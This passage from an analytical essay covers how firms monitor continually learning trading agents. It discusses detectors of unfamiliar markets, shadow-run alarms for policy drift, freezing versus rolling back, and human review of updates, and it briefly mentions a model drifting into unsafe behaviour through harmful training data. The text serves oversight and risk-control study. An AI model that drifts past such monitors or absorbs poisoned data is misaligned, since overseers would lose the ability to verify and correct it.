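FineFT had a smaller drawdown than the most profitable alternative in all four markets, but a higher return only for Bitcoin. For Polkadot, it missed most of the available profit. Qin and colleagues state that it had the lowest risk in every market, but in their results a method called RAQR had drawdowns of only 4.7 per cent for Polkadot and 6.1 per cent for Ether, although it lost about 4 per cent and 6 per cent in those markets. They report one result per method and market, so the effect of the random seed is unknown.

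On Bitcoin, the conservative policy controlled trading most of the time, and its share grew as the test moved further from the training period. In the researchers' chart, a version without the threshold had lower returns than the full system but higher returns than any single agent. They don't report that version's drawdown, so it is hard to tell how much of the lower risk comes from the conservative policy. They also describe a day in July 2023 when the system closed its BNB position because the market looked unfamiliar, just before the price fell, but one example chosen afterwards isn't enough to tell how often the system closes positions needlessly.

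FineFT detects unfamiliar markets, not policy drift. Its networks receive market indicators but no information about the agents' positions. If someone replaced the bull-market specialist with a retrained one that takes twice the position, every score would stay the same, and the system would select the new agent whenever it would have selected the old one. The shadow run can detect policy drift but may miss an unfamiliar market. If the market is unlike anything in the training data, the agent and the validated version may make the same bad choice, leaving no gap between them.

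The threshold can also cause drift. If a firm retrains all of FineFT's networks on data that include a recent crash, crash conditions will become familiar to the system, so in the next crash it will pick a trading agent where it would previously have used the conservative policy. The system could then take much more risk even though the threshold, the conservative policy and the position limits are unchanged. A firm that uses such a detector should also keep the validated version's detector running and compare how often each one triggers the conservative policy.

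### Whether to freeze, roll back or keep learning

When an alarm goes off, the firm can let the agent carry on, stop further learning, or restore the validated version. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that deployed agents should never stop learning. On that view, the last two responses would often be mistakes.

The argument applies to agents that still receive a reward after release and work in a world too complex to master in training. The agent's own actions change that world, as when markets respond to automated trading. Outside conditions also shift, people revise the agent's goals, and situations arise that were not in the training data. No fixed policy stays best under these conditions, so the best agent keeps adjusting.

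One experiment used a simulated pendulum whose hinge gradually rusted. An agent learned throughout a run of 250,000 steps, and the researchers saved a frozen copy of it every 30,000 steps. As friction grew, the frozen copies no longer pushed hard enough to keep the pendulum upright, while the learning agent stayed close to the best possible performance. The trend was the same across 30 runs. Without rust, the later frozen copies performed as well as the learning agent.

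A shadow alarm would probably have gone off in this experiment, because the learner pushed harder than its frozen copies, and restoring a copy would have let the pendulum fall. The same can happen in trading. Suppose a coin's volatility doubles from 1 to 2 per cent a day. The validated version, trained in the calm period, still holds a position of 1.0, while the updated agent has cut its position to 0.5. The gap of −0.5 would trigger any sensible alarm, but the smaller position keeps the agent's daily swings at 1 per cent of the portfolio, and restoring the validated version would double them.

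One argument for freezing an agent's parameters is that a firm's test reports, security reviews and approvals all refer to one exact set of parameters, so an update leaves the firm with evidence about a model it no longer uses. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), which concerns language models, calls this "loss of certification" and describes it as the main drawback of continual learning. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) warns that a previously safe model could drift into unsafe behaviour, either by accident or because someone has fed it harmful data. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) adds that "a successful single update is not evidence of sustained assurance", so passing one check doesn't show that later updates are safe.

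Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed policy isn't a safe alternative, because it either degrades or needs people to step in, and both carry risks. This is a good argument against freezing a trading agent for years, but a less convincing one for letting every updated policy trade immediately, for two reasons.

The first is the quality of the feedback. Their best examples are Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers, and Lyft's system for matching drivers with riders. Cursor Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and after learning from users' reactions it made 21 per cent fewer suggestions with a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. Lyft handles hundreds of millions of matches a year and gained more than $30 million in annual revenue. An agent that trades once a day gets only about 250 rewards a year, most of them noise. If the reward is profit alone, it also doesn't measure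 risk, so a 0.2 rise in beta could go uncorrected for the life of the firm. Behdin and colleagues limit their position to cases where trustworthy feedback exists. They name stock trading as a field where updates directed by people may be inadequate, because performance has no upper bound, but they don't discuss how noisy its rewards are.

The second reason concerns who decides on an update. They accept that scheduled retraining is a form of continual learning, but object that people choose when it happens, which limits the agent to what people know. For risk control, that human decision is useful because people can veto an update. Cursor Tab gives up some speed for control by releasing a new model every one and a half to two hours instead of changing with each request. A trading agent could likewise learn all day on a separate copy and release a version only after an automatic test, which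 is compatible with the argument that the best agent never stops learning.

The practical advice from Behdin and colleagues is closer to the opposing view than their thesis suggests. They recommend monitoring the agent continuously and keeping a fallback policy for when it behaves unexpectedly. But they also advise treating saved models as evolving rather than fixed, which would leave a firm without the stable reference that a shadow run needs. They praise Lyft for alternating between policies in live use to measure the effect of each. A trading firm could do the same to learn how real markets respond to both versions, but it would pay trading costs at every switch and still need years to see a difference in profit.

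A language-model trader can keep learning while its parameters stay frozen. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), the model learns through an external memory, which avoids a new safety evaluation for each change to the parameters. The agent's risk-taking can still change as the notes in this memory change, but people can read the notes and restore an earlier set. *Context Scaling* (2026) recommends saving versions of memories and models and keeping a separate record of rollbacks for each. A firm could then undo a bad note without discarding a good model update.

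Rolling back can also cause problems. It restores the agent's old parameters but leaves its current portfolio in place. If the agent has 80 per cent of the portfolio invested during a crash and the validated version would have 40 per cent, the restored version will try to sell 40 per cent of the portfolio's value into a falling market. Repeated rollbacks after false alarms would also leave the firm using an increasingly old policy.

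Temporarily restricting the agent is usually a better first response than stopping it or letting it trade freely, because an alarm shows that the policies differ before anyone knows which is right. *MI9* (2025) proposes a system for supervising AI agents and uses a trading agent as an example. If the agent's position sizes keep departing from their usual pattern while its goal stays the same, the system monitors it more closely and limits its positions until a person has reviewed the change. Federal Reserve guidance excludes agentic AI, but it similarly allows banks that urgently need a model before validation is complete to limit its use or monitor it more closely in the meantime.

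For an agent that only buys, one simple limit is to cap its position at the smaller of the positions chosen by the agent and the validated version. In the coin example, this would leave the updated agent's cautious 0.5 unchanged. In a crash where the agent chooses 0.8 and the validated version chooses 0.4, the limit would stop further buying, and a person would decide how quickly to sell the excess. The firm gives up some profit when the larger position would have been the right one. The limit is unsuitable for an agent that hedges other holdings, because a smaller hedge leaves the firm with more risk.

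The reviewer then needs to see the exposure gap for each type of market, the volatility over the same days, and how both versions behave on stored crises. If the change is sound adaptation, the firm should validate the new version and make it the reference. *MI9* accepts a new baseline only when a change of goal fits a consistent pattern of behaviour, and it keeps checking for manipulation of the goals. Consistency alone would be a poor test for a trading agent, because an agent that had doubled its exposure in every volatile market would pass.
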